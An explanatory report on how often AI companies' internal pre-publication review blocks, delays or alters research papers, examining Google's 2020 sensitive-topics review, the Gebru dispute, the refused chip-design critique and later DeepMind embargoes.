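# How often does pre-publication review block, delay or alter AI papers?

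## What is pre-publication review at an AI lab, and what counts as changing a paper?

Pre-publication review is the approval that an organisation requires before its staff may release a research paper. Many companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) require it because a paper can reveal a product secret, embarrass the employer or help someone do harm. The company may ask for changes, delay the paper or refuse to release it. No AI lab is known to have published a full count of these decisions, so it is hard to say how often each one happens. The evidence includes journalists' reports of individual cases, general statements from companies and a few surveys of researchers' views.

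*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) uses "pre-publication review" to mean a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethical implications of publishing. Most of the researchers surveyed favoured it. Company review covers much more than ethics, so a researcher could support review as the survey described it and still resent their employer's review process.

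### The path of a paper

Authors share a draft with colleagues and then, at companies with a review process, submit it for approval. Practice differs between companies and over time. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, told staff in a December 2020 email that every paper bound for an outside venue went through review and that reviewers needed two weeks. Platformer printed the email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. At DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper is worth publishing, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

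Once the company approves a paper, its authors usually post a preprint, a version that anyone can read online before outside experts have judged it. They also usually submit the paper to a conference, which in AI carries the weight that a journal carries in other fields. Other researchers then assess the paper without knowing who wrote it, a process called peer review in which the company has no part. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) gives the dates for one of the field's leading conferences. Abstracts are due by 4 May and full papers by 6 May, with decisions on 24 September. A preprint can therefore be public for twenty weeks before the conference decides whether to accept the paper. For many papers, company approval is the last serious check before the public can read them.

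Conference rules also limit what a late objection can achieve. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows authors to withdraw a paper at any point, but not to add or remove names after the abstract deadline. A company that objects in June can therefore press its staff to withdraw the paper, but cannot have their names removed while the paper stays under consideration. The handbook also states that authors remain bound by their own institutions' review requirements. Even a short delay can make a paper miss a conference. If company review takes two weeks, a paper for the 6 May deadline has to reach the reviewers by 22 April, and a team that misses that date must find another conference.

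### Why companies review

The most obvious reason for review is to protect trade secrets. A paper that explains how a lab trained a model reveals the method to competitors, and a public description can defeat a later patent application because patent offices generally require an invention to be new. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what the independent organisations that test their models can publish, for fear that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

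Legal exposure often comes from data. NeurIPS expects authors to respect copyright and dataset licences and to obtain consent for real people's data, and a paper that describes its data honestly may show that the company did not meet these expectations. Companies tend to group legal risk with reputational risk, although the two are separate. For example, in December 2020 Dave and Dastin of Reuters quoted an internal Google page that warned of projects that raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

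Some reviewers also judge scientific quality, much as a conference would. Others assess how likely someone is to misuse the work to do damage. In a 2019 statement quoted in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), Google said it reviews research for risks of abuse before sharing it. Google said it weighs the size of the benefit against the downside, and considers how unusual the work is and what could reduce the risk.

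A refusal is *hazard-motivated* if the reviewers acted because the paper could help someone cause harm, and *commercially or reputationally motivated* if they acted to protect the company's products, secrets or image. The two motives are often hard to separate. A paper showing how to break the safeguards of the company's own chatbot is both dangerous and embarrassing, and only the reviewers know which concern mattered more. Companies also have an incentive to give the more respectable reason. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry about labs using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that companies could cite responsible release to suppress unwelcome findings about a model. When Google refused a paper on language models in 2020, it cited the paper's quality; Timnit Gebru, a co-author, called the refusal silencing. A company's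 stated reason for a decision is therefore evidence of what it was willing to say, and may not be its actual reason.

### Five outcomes

The simplest outcome is that review *approves a paper unchanged*, and it goes out as the authors submitted it.

A paper is *altered* if review led to changes in its text, results, author list or accompanying material. This covers anything from a corrected date or a softened sentence in the conclusion to the loss of the main experiment. The author list is included because removing a name hides who did the work and where. In the 2020 dispute, Google wanted the paper retracted or, failing that, its employees' names removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020).

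A paper is *delayed* if review made it appear later than its authors were ready to release it. Read strictly, this covers nearly every reviewed paper, since reading takes time, so a useful count needs a threshold, such as the normal time from submission to decision. An embargo, which is a fixed waiting period for a finished paper, is easier to classify. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting.

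A paper is *blocked* if review refused release and it never appeared, or appeared only without the organisation's consent.

Last, researchers *never submitted* some papers because they expected a refusal. This is self-censorship, as is softening a paper in advance or not starting it, and a review log doesn't record it. One DeepMind researcher quoted in the Financial Times report said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. The remark is a guess about a hypothetical paper and doesn't document an actual case, but a researcher who believes it has little reason to write up the next such idea for publication.

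One paper can fall under several of these headings. Suppose a team at an AI lab finishes a paper on 8 April. Before submitting it for review, the lead author removes a comparison in which the company's product does worse than a rival's, because she expects an argument. On 22 April the reviewers reject the paper because one section reveals how the training data was put together. The team cuts that section to a paragraph and resubmits, and the company's lawyers clear the new version on 20 May. By then the NeurIPS deadline has passed. The team posts the preprint on 21 May, 43 days after finishing the paper.

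A tally of this lab's decisions on 1 May would have counted the paper as refused, but by the end of the year it would have counted as altered, to protect a trade secret, and delayed, partly by legal review. The length of the delay depends on whether it is measured to the preprint or to the conference where the paper finally appeared. No tally records the missing comparison, which might have interested readers most.

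### What a rate needs

To calculate how often review leads to a given outcome, divide the number of papers that met that outcome by the number that went into review. Reported cases supply at best part of the numerator, and no denominator. Suppose journalists learn of ten blocked papers at one company. If its reviewers handled 50 papers in that period, they blocked at least 20%; if they handled 2,000, they blocked at least 0.5%. These are minimums because some refusals never leak. The number of published papers is a poor substitute for the denominator because it leaves out the blocked ones.

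A correct blocking rate can still mislead if authors adapt to review. Suppose researchers at a lab finish 100 papers in a year and submit them all, and reviewers refuse ten, a blocking rate of 10%. The next year the researchers finish another 100 but, having learned what the reviewers dislike, submit only 85. The reviewers refuse two. The blocking rate has fallen to 2.4%, but the number of finished papers that go unpublished has risen from ten to 17.

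The rate for one outcome, such as blocking, is a poor guide to the rate for another, such as alteration. Reviewers who can negotiate over wording have less need to refuse papers, so a lab might alter nine papers in ten and block none. Another lab might approve almost every paper unchanged but block the three a year that would have mattered to outsiders. An embargo may even lower the blocking rate by giving a worried manager a milder option than refusal. Dean wrote in his email that Google had approved "dozens" of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors and that papers often need changes, but neither statement is enough to calculate a rate.

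Data on review decisions also need to include the reason for each one. If a lab refused 20 of 400 papers, and 18 of the refusals were for weak experiments, the 5% refusal rate would be nearly worthless as evidence about secrecy or fear of misuse.

### Withholding a paper and withholding a model

Much of the public argument about openness in AI has been about things other than papers. A lab that has trained a model can release a written account of it, the code, the training data, the model itself, or some combination. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, arranges what can be released on an eight-step scale: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a finished product. Each step makes the work easier for outsiders to use. Whittlestone and Ovadya note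 that a lab also chooses when to release something and to whom.

Researchers hold the steps to different standards. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which 524 researchers answered at least in part in autumn 2019, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said that they must always share the trained model. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) also treats releasing models and publishing research as separate decisions, both of which a company's board might oversee.

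GPT-2 is the case that people most often mistake for a withheld paper. It was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by present standards. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019 and published a technical paper about it the same day. The company also released a much smaller version, with code for generating text. It withheld the full model's trained parameters, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

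OpenAI then began a staged release, putting out larger and larger versions and watching what people did with each. A medium-sized model came out in May and a larger one in August. By then OpenAI was also letting four research organisations study the full-size model, and it reported having spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The full model came out on 5 November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) confirms. OpenAI said at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although one partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Some prominent researchers had been scathing from the start. Zachary Lipton, whom Whittlestone and Ovadya cite, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

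The full model arrived 264 days after the paper. GPT-2 therefore belongs near the top of a list of delayed models, but it is not a delayed paper. Code and data are accompanying material, so withholding them would count as altering the paper if the authors had meant to release them and a reviewer had removed them. But OpenAI presented the withholding as a release strategy for the model, and its posts describe no change to the paper. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own report on the episode, names staged release and internal review processes as separate approaches.

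The same pattern recurred in April 2026 with a far more capable system, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) of more than 240 pages on the model's abilities and risks, but declined to make the model generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work. A company can also do the reverse, selling access to a model to anyone who pays but never publishing the paper that explains how it works.

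## What did the 2020 reporting on Google's sensitive-topics review establish?

Outsiders know more about paper review at Google than at any other AI company, largely because of events there in December 2020. Early that month Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on the ethics of AI, lost her job in a dispute over a paper. On 23 December Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described changes to other papers in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). They reported that Google had added a new round of review that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

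### The new review

Eight current and former employees told Dave and Dastin that Google had added the sensitive-topics review to its existing checks for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. On internal webpages, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. The reporters could not date the page they quoted, but three current employees said the policy began in June 2020.

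The list had dozens of topics, including face analysis, sentiment analysis (using software to judge the feeling expressed in a text) and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also included China, Iran, Israel, religion, COVID-19, insurance and the oil industry. Other topics were close to the business of Google and its parent company, Alphabet: self-driving vehicles, home security, location data, telecoms, systems that recommend web content, and bias in Google's own services. None of the topics that Reuters named is a standard misuse concern such as weapons or hacking. Based on those topics, Google seems to have been more concerned about its reputation and legal position than about papers that could help someone do harm.

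Google wanted the consultation to happen before the research began. If a team dropped an idea at that stage, journalists would have no draft to compare with a published version. Reuters reported no such case, and its three examples are all published papers.

Dave and Dastin wrote that Google officials had intervened in some projects at "later stages", but they did not trace each request to the sensitive-topics review. Their reporting is evidence that Google's reviewers and managers changed three papers, though it doesn't show that the new policy caused all three changes.

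Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, said they believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of the harms of technology. Mitchell said that if Google stopped qualified researchers from publishing for reasons out of line with good peer review, it had a serious censorship problem. Google declined to comment for the story, which therefore gave only the employees' account of the three papers. The story did include a statement from earlier that month in which Jeff Dean said Google supported scholarship on AI ethics and was working to improve its review, since too many checks could become "cumbersome".

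### The paper on recommender systems

The best-documented case is a paper on recommender systems, which select the videos, posts or products a user sees. Google's YouTube depends on them. In the summer of 2020, shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the "real challenges". A researcher later wrote to the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products. The reporters heard this correspondence read out and saw a draft that mentioned YouTube.

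A July 2021 version of the paper, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), is public. It describes how companies have adjusted their recommenders to serve values such as fairness and well-being, and discusses Facebook, Twitter, Spotify, Yahoo and Flipboard by name. It mentions a classifier of abusive comments built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, but doesn't discuss YouTube, which is an odd gap in a survey of large commercial recommenders.

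The change of tone is harder to judge. According to Dave and Dastin, the draft contained "concerns" that recommenders can promote disinformation, unfair results and too little diversity of content, and can lead to political polarisation. They wrote that the published paper instead described the systems as able to promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In the July 2021 version, those words describe what earlier researchers had argued recommenders *should* do. The same sentence still refers to harms, because it lists reducing addiction and polarisation among the goals. Elsewhere, Stray and colleagues complain that the industry's handling of such problems is "fundamentally reactive". If the 2020 text was the same, the Reuters summary made the published paper sound more positive than it was, but the authors may have revised the passage in between.

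Reuters noticed that the published paper did not credit any Google researchers, but could not find out why. The July 2021 version lists two additional authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. According to a footnote, their employer had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions. The footnote doesn't include the employer's name or a reason for the decision, but based on the Reuters account, the employer was almost certainly Google.

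Based on this evidence, review changed both the text and the author list. The change to the author list was temporary, so someone who looked only at the current version would miss it unless they read the footnote.

### The paper on translation

The reporters relied on one source for the second case and did not give the paper's title. The source said that a December 2020 paper on "understanding a foreign language" had referred to mistakes made by Google Translate, and that the authors softened the reference after company reviewers asked them to. According to Reuters, the authors stated in the published version that they had used Google Translate, and wrote in a separate sentence that part of their method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

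That phrase makes it possible to identify the paper with fair confidence. The phrase appears in *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), a set of language tests for Persian released on 11 December. Three of the 25 authors worked at Google. In one test, a computer has to judge whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For this test, the team ran pairs of English sentences from an existing dataset through Google Translate, and Persian speakers then corrected the output.

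Khashabi and colleagues also report that native speakers corrected about 66.4% of the items produced by Google Translate for one test, and 65.6% for a second test built from pairs of questions. Some of these corrections may have been tiny, since the paper counts "some form of correction" without grading it. If this is the right paper, review softened a remark about errors but left in a correction rate that is more damaging than most remarks would be.

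Nobody outside Google can check the original sentence, because no draft is public. A footnote says the authors' views are their own and "not attributable to the company they work for", which might also be a result of review or just a routine disclaimer. The reported change to the sentence is the smallest of the reported alterations and the least well supported.

### The paper on training data

The third paper had the most difficulty getting through review. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that a language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2 and used several statistical measures to pick out those it was most likely to have memorised. They then checked 1,800 of these by searching the web and, with OpenAI's help, the original training data. They confirmed that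 604 were memorised, including some that contained names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Only four of the paper's twelve authors worked at Google. The others were at universities, OpenAI or Apple, so at least for this paper, Google's reviewers were also deciding what people outside the company could publish.

A Google employee described the review as a "long-haul", with more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, according to correspondence that Reuters obtained. A person familiar with the matter said a draft had explained how a model's disclosures could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After the reviews, the authors removed these legal risks from the paper, which appeared in mid-December. The number of emails doesn't establish a delay in this report's sense, because Reuters didn't say when the authors were ready to publish.

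On 8 February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, the paper's lead author, emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he wrote that the lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said the lawyers had also required them to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content, and references to Google technology.

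This time Google responded, denying that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and saying it had no objection to the subject. It said the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately, so the lawyers had edited it thoroughly. That explanation is plausible for "breach" and "sensitive", which have particular meanings in privacy law, and a company has good reason to stop its staff from loosely asserting that a common practice is illegal. It is much less convincing for "concerns", which isn't ordinarily a legal term.

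The version posted on 14 December 2020 matches only part of Carlini's list. Its main text has no passage on copyright infringement or European privacy law, which is consistent with both Reuters reports. But Carlini and colleagues use "sensitive" repeatedly, describe one kind of memorisation as "worrying", mention "ethical concerns" and call one type of attack "significantly more dangerous" than others. They also name a Google product, pointing out that Google trained Gmail's autocomplete feature on private messages and that extracting those messages would break confidentiality.

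The lawyers may have dropped these demands during the hundred emails, or some of the edits may have concerned a different version. Reuters did not date the edits. Either way, a count of altered papers should rely on the changes that reached print, which may differ from those reviewers demanded. The published paper kept its main result but is missing the possible legal implications, which a company training such models would probably least like its own employees to spell out.

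### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Gebru's paper is the most famous of these cases, though Reuters could not determine whether it went through the sensitive-topics review. She wrote it with four other Google employees and several outside researchers. It described the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and biases, and later appeared as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

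The two sides agree on much of the sequence. The authors submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval the next day, according to Vice. They then sent it to a computer science conference. About six weeks later, Gebru's manager's manager told her to retract it by 27 November.

MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Dean gave the company's account in an email to staff, which he later put online. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and that it had gone to the conference before the reviewers could respond. A team from several departments then read it and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". Dean said the authors had discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored later work on making them more efficient, and had raised the problem of bias but ignored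 recent work on reducing it. He wrote that Gebru replied with conditions for staying, which included being given the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback. Google would not meet the conditions and accepted what it regarded as her resignation.

Gebru denied that she had resigned and said Google had fired her. She tweeted that she had asked to negotiate. She described the review in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months, she said, those teams only asked for updates. She was then invited to a meeting about two hours before it began, and learned there that "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper. Her manager later offered to read her the criticisms from a confidential document, without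 telling her who had written them. She sent a detailed written response, which she said her superiors ignored. Staff who supported her gave a similar account in an open letter. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the letter said the authors had consulted nearly 30 colleagues and that Google's leaders had provided no written feedback.

Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the 2018 protests over sexual harassment at the company, published a letter supporting her that drew on data from Google's internal reviews. Vice reported from the letter that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. If "most" means more than half, fewer than 9% came earlier than that. Google may have had a two-week rule, but few papers seem to have been approved two weeks before they were due.

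That weakens Dean's complaint but doesn't refute it, because the figures record when Google approved papers, and he complained about when Gebru and her co-authors submitted theirs for review. A team that submitted a draft two weeks early and got approval on the last day would have followed the rule, yet would count among the approvals that came right before the deadline. The approvals that came after the deadline are stronger evidence. Unless those teams had all missed their deadlines, many had routinely sent their papers to conferences before Google approved them. Gebru and her co-authors had at least obtained approval before the deadline. The letter's figures don't show how often Google withdrew a paper after submission, which we would need to know to tell whether it had singled this one out. The account in Vice doesn't give the number of papers behind the 41% or the period they covered.

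Dean was still criticizing the paper's quality in February 2021, when he told a staff meeting that it cited environmental data that was wrong "by close to a factor of a hundred" and that its authors had passed over better numbers and Google's own work on reducing emissions. Gebru defended the citation and told Reuters that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper. Dean may have been right about the literature, but authors can usually fix missing references and a bad estimate in a revision, and Gebru wrote that she had asked what she could change. The quality objections are therefore a better explanation for Google wanting changes than for its ordering a retraction.

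A version of the paper went online in January 2021 without any Google affiliation and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said through her lawyer that her name was removed because of a company order. Google fired her in February for moving electronic files out of the company, which she said she did to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

By this report's definitions, Google *blocked* the paper, because it refused release and the paper appeared outside the company. But careful people could classify this decision, the best-known review decision in AI, differently. The paper was arguably *altered* instead, because Google had been willing to accept the removal of its employees' names and the January version carried no Google affiliation.

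### What Google promised to change

At the same February meeting, Google's research executives said they were working to regain trust, according to a recording Reuters heard. Dean said the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that the company had to be comfortable with the discomfort caused by research that criticized it. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, described a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and help researchers through the reviews. Some teams were already trying it, and everyone would have it by the end of June. She said most papers would not need extra vetting.

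Dean also apologised to staff that month for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to Bloomberg. He did not withdraw his criticism of the paper.

Google later reported in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had followed through, updating its research review process "to increase consistency and transparency" after "a prominent researcher left". The document doesn't describe the new rules or give the number of decisions made under them. A more consistent process could alter fewer papers, or it could alter more by applying to everyone the treatment that Carlini had objected to. Google also listed a paper on the environmental impact of large models among the year's publications, so that subject was evidently not forbidden, but the listing doesn't show whether its researchers could have published unflattering findings. By 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind were describing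 new restrictions there.

### Why three cases in 1,000 projects is not a rate

Dean gave the only figure in the Reuters report that looks like a denominator. He said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects in total. Dividing the three known cases by 1,000 projects gives 0.3%, which would make interference very rare.

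The numerator of three is too low by an unknown amount. Dave and Dastin wrote of "at least" three cases, which they found by talking to a limited number of employees and reading the correspondence that reached them. They were also looking specifically for pressure to soften criticism of Google, so a paper that lawyers had held for months over a patent would not have been on their list. Their list also omits Gebru's paper, which would raise the figure to 0.4%.

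The denominator has other problems. It covers a year, but the sensitive-topics policy had been in place for only about six months. It counts projects, and one project can produce several papers or none. Because it measures a year's output, it may also leave out papers that Google refused to release.

Most of the 1,000 projects probably had nothing to do with a listed topic either. A reviewer would have little reason to ask for a positive tone in a paper on faster matrix multiplication, for example. Three cases out of the 200 papers on responsible AI is 1.5%. If only half of those papers appeared after the policy began, the figure is 3%, ten times the 0.3% for all 1,000 projects, even though the evidence about what the reviewers did is the same. Both higher figures assume that all three papers were among the 200, and the one on Persian language tests may well not have been.

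Dean's own remark that papers often need changes in review is the best reason to distrust the low figure of 0.3%. If "often" means even one paper in ten, Google was altering more than 30 times as many papers as that figure implies. Many of those changes would have been ordinary corrections that the authors welcomed. The three Reuters cases involve changes that somebody resented enough to tell a journalist about, and it is unknown how many similar cases went unreported.

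Google kept records of when it approved papers, which let the employees who defended Gebru calculate that 41% of approvals came after the deadline. The same records would presumably show how many papers were submitted for review and how many Google rejected, so the company could calculate a rejection rate.

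## Which papers and reports have been held back or changed for business reasons since 2021?

The best-documented refusal since 2021 was also at Google. In early 2022 the company declined to publish a paper in which some of its own researchers criticised its work on designing computer chips, and both sides later described the decision in court filings. Later reports are less well documented. Most describe a policy more than particular papers, and they rely on journalists' anonymous sources.

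### Google's refusal of a critique of its chip-design work

A computer chip has some large components, such as blocks of memory, and a huge number of small ones. Their positions determine how long the wires are, which affects the chip's speed and power use. In April 2020 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie posted a preprint about a system that learns through trial and error (reinforcement learning) where to place the large components. Jeff Dean was a co-author. The team described the layouts as "superhuman or comparable", and the journal Nature published a version of the paper in June 2021.

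Satrajit Chatterjee managed another team at Google Research, and part of his job was to find out whether the system had commercial potential. He gives his account in his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), which he signed under penalty of perjury. His team compared Google's system with older methods, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it and, early on, some that don't. In October 2020 he told Dean and others that annealing "seems to reliably outperform" reinforcement learning. A second study in March 2021, meant to reconcile the two teams, found the methods about equal on most sections of a chip, with annealing quicker overall and better on crowded sections. A member of Mirhoseini and Goldie's team reproduced those results.

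After the Nature paper came out, Chatterjee and three Google colleagues began work on a rebuttal, usually known as "Stronger Baselines". Scientists from outside Google joined them. They added a comparison with RePlAce, an academic placement program, on public test cases that chip researchers had used for nearly two decades. The draft reported that RePlAce's layouts had 26% better wire length and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. It also reported that six hours of annealing beat Google's system even when that system had first been trained for 48 hours on the same chip sections.

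On 1 November 2021, the authors asked for permission to publish. Jay Yagnik, a Google vice president, set up a special committee to consider the request, and on 23 March 2022 the committee told Chatterjee that they could not publish. The decision took 142 days, about ten times as long as the two weeks Dean had said in 2020 that reviewers needed.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) dates the committee's decision to February 2022. The two dates may refer to two stages of the same decision. In an email of 18 February, Chatterjee objected to "not publishing our paper before further experiments are conducted". The committee had probably asked for more experiments by then, and it refused publication outright a month later.

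### The stated reason and the possible motives

Google told Reuters that it refused the paper for not meeting the company's standards, Paresh Dave reported in Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). Google gave the New York Times the same reason, according to Android Police.

Jon Orwant, who chaired the committee, explained the decision more fully in a sworn declaration. Goldie and colleagues quote him as concluding that the draft's claims "are not scientifically backed by the experiments". Other people at Google had reproduced the Nature results, which cast doubt on the much poorer figures the draft gave for the same system. Goldie and colleagues say they also gave the committee one-line scripts that got better results from their system than those in the draft, good enough to beat annealing.

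If so, the draft had a serious flaw, because a comparison means little when one of the methods is set up badly. Goldie and colleagues don't say whether their scripts also beat RePlAce, the program behind the 26% figure, though they note that their system did better than RePlAce in a later outside study. The reproduction by their own teammate doesn't support the draft either, because it concerned the March 2021 study, which had made weaker claims and found the two methods close to equal.

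Chatterjee says that Orwant reported up to Dean, that Yagnik reported to Dean directly, and that Yagnik refused Chatterjee's request for a truly independent committee. If he is right, it is hard to accept Goldie and colleagues' description of the committee as independent. Orwant may have judged the science correctly, but few journals would let an author's subordinate decide whether to print a rebuttal of the author's paper.

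Google was also less demanding with the original paper, which made the company look good, than with the critique, which spent almost five months in review. According to Chatterjee, the company did not put the Nature version through its usual internal approval. Android Police reported that Goldie said revisions to the 2020 preprint did not need the full process. The two sides therefore seem to agree that the Nature version skipped the full review, but disagree about whether that was proper.

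Chatterjee's evidence for a commercial motive concerns a possible cloud-computing contract worth $120 million. The customer, which his complaint calls Company S, made chip-design software, and he feared that exaggerated results would mislead it into signing. In a September 2020 email, his manager asked him whether sharing the annealing comparison with Company S might "somehow strengthen our partnership in cloud". The email suggests that at least one manager was considering the research and the contract together, but it predates the committee by more than a year. The complaint's account of the committee's work doesn't mention the contract.

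A reputational motive is easier to support, because publishing the critique would have meant that Google openly contradicted a celebrated paper by its head of research. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and a committee with no stake could also have rejected a draft with the flaw that Orwant described. Google confirmed that it refused to publish the critique, but the reason is still in dispute.

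### What became of the critique and its authors

Google fired Chatterjee shortly after the refusal. According to Slashdot's *Another Firing Among Google's AI Brain Trust, and More Discord*, the New York Times cited four people familiar with the firing and dated it to March 2022. The complaint gives 23 May, which must be a mistake, since Reuters had reported the firing on 2 May and Chatterjee sued on 6 May. He says he had told the committee he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board. Goldie told the New York Times that Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about their work. His lawyer denied this.

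The lawsuit may never establish why Google refused to publish the paper. Chatterjee sued over his dismissal, and he states repeatedly in his complaint that he is not treating the refusal to publish as a punishment in itself. Google argued that the dispute was "a disagreement between scientists". In July 2023 a California judge tentatively ruled that the retaliation claims could go ahead, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the judge made no finding about the paper or the committee.

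Someone anonymously posted a draft of the critique in March 2022, and two Google workers confirmed to Reuters that it was genuine. Chatterjee says he did not leak it and doesn't know who did. The critique still counts as blocked, like Timnit Gebru's paper. Igor Markov, whom Goldie and colleagues identify as one of its authors, later used the draft in a critique of the Nature paper for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Goldie and colleagues complain that he did not disclose his part in writing the draft.

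Outside experts had similar doubts. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher who had read both papers, told Reuters he had never seen a paper without a good point of comparison. In September 2023 Nature warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). The journal also withdrew an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng, who had reviewed the paper and had since changed his mind. Kahng's group had tried to reproduce the method and found that human experts usually beat it.

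Goldie and colleagues reply that Kahng's group left out the practice stage, stopped training too early and used much less computing power. They also report that Nature finished its investigation in April 2024, decided that little needed correcting and published an addendum that September. Google's committee had tried to settle the dispute internally in early 2022, but the two sides were still arguing in public more than two years later.

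The dispute also revealed results that Google could not publish because of its contracts. In May 2020 the company compared its system with human experts and two commercial programs on 20 chip sections. Goldie and colleagues report that the system beat one program 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. They say that the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons. In an email to Dean about what is apparently the same study, Chatterjee wrote that a third of one program's runs had failed, that nobody had diagnosed the failures, and that Google's 13 first places belonged to eight different versions of its system. Readers of the Nature paper could not check either account. If the authors left the comparison out because they knew about the licences, a review log would have no record of it.

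Managers can also put pressure on researchers before a paper reaches review. Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a Google research scientist, worked on an internal report comparing the two methods, then had his name removed at the request of his manager, a co-author of the Nature paper. In June 2021 Yazdanbakhsh asked Chatterjee to restore his name, writing that he was "afraid of retaliation". Chatterjee alleges that Google later denied him a promotion because he had spent so much time on "Stronger Baselines" after being told to work on other things. The internal report was never a public paper, so the removal of his name doesn't count as an alteration here. But a scientist who had been through this would have good reason to hesitate before writing another critique.

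### Google's decision to share less, 2023

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jeff Dean told his researchers at Google to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. The Washington Post reported this in May, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Google would now hold papers back until it had used the work in its products. According to the Post, Dean's reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

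The motive is unusually clear here because the executive in charge reportedly explained it to his own staff, but the effect on particular papers is much less clear. A hold that ends when a product ships has no fixed length. It delays a paper by only a few months if the method ships quickly, but if the product team drops the method, the paper may never appear, even though no reviewer has refused it. A log of decisions could list such a paper as pending for years.

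The reporting doesn't provide a usable baseline either. The Post counted nearly 500 studies since 2019 on Google Research's website, but in 2020 Dean spoke of more than 1,000 projects in a single year. The two figures must measure different things. Comparing the number of papers published after the change with the wrong figure could suggest a collapse in publishing or no change.

### DeepMind's embargo, 2025

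Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the combined lab had stricter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and several required approvals for each paper. The newspaper's sources for these rules were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

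*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, cites three former employees who said that DeepMind was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main AI model, compared with its rivals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* goes further, stating that researchers cannot publish such papers at all. The difference affects any count of blocked papers, because a ban would block every such paper, while reluctance might lead only to a long argument and a softened paragraph.

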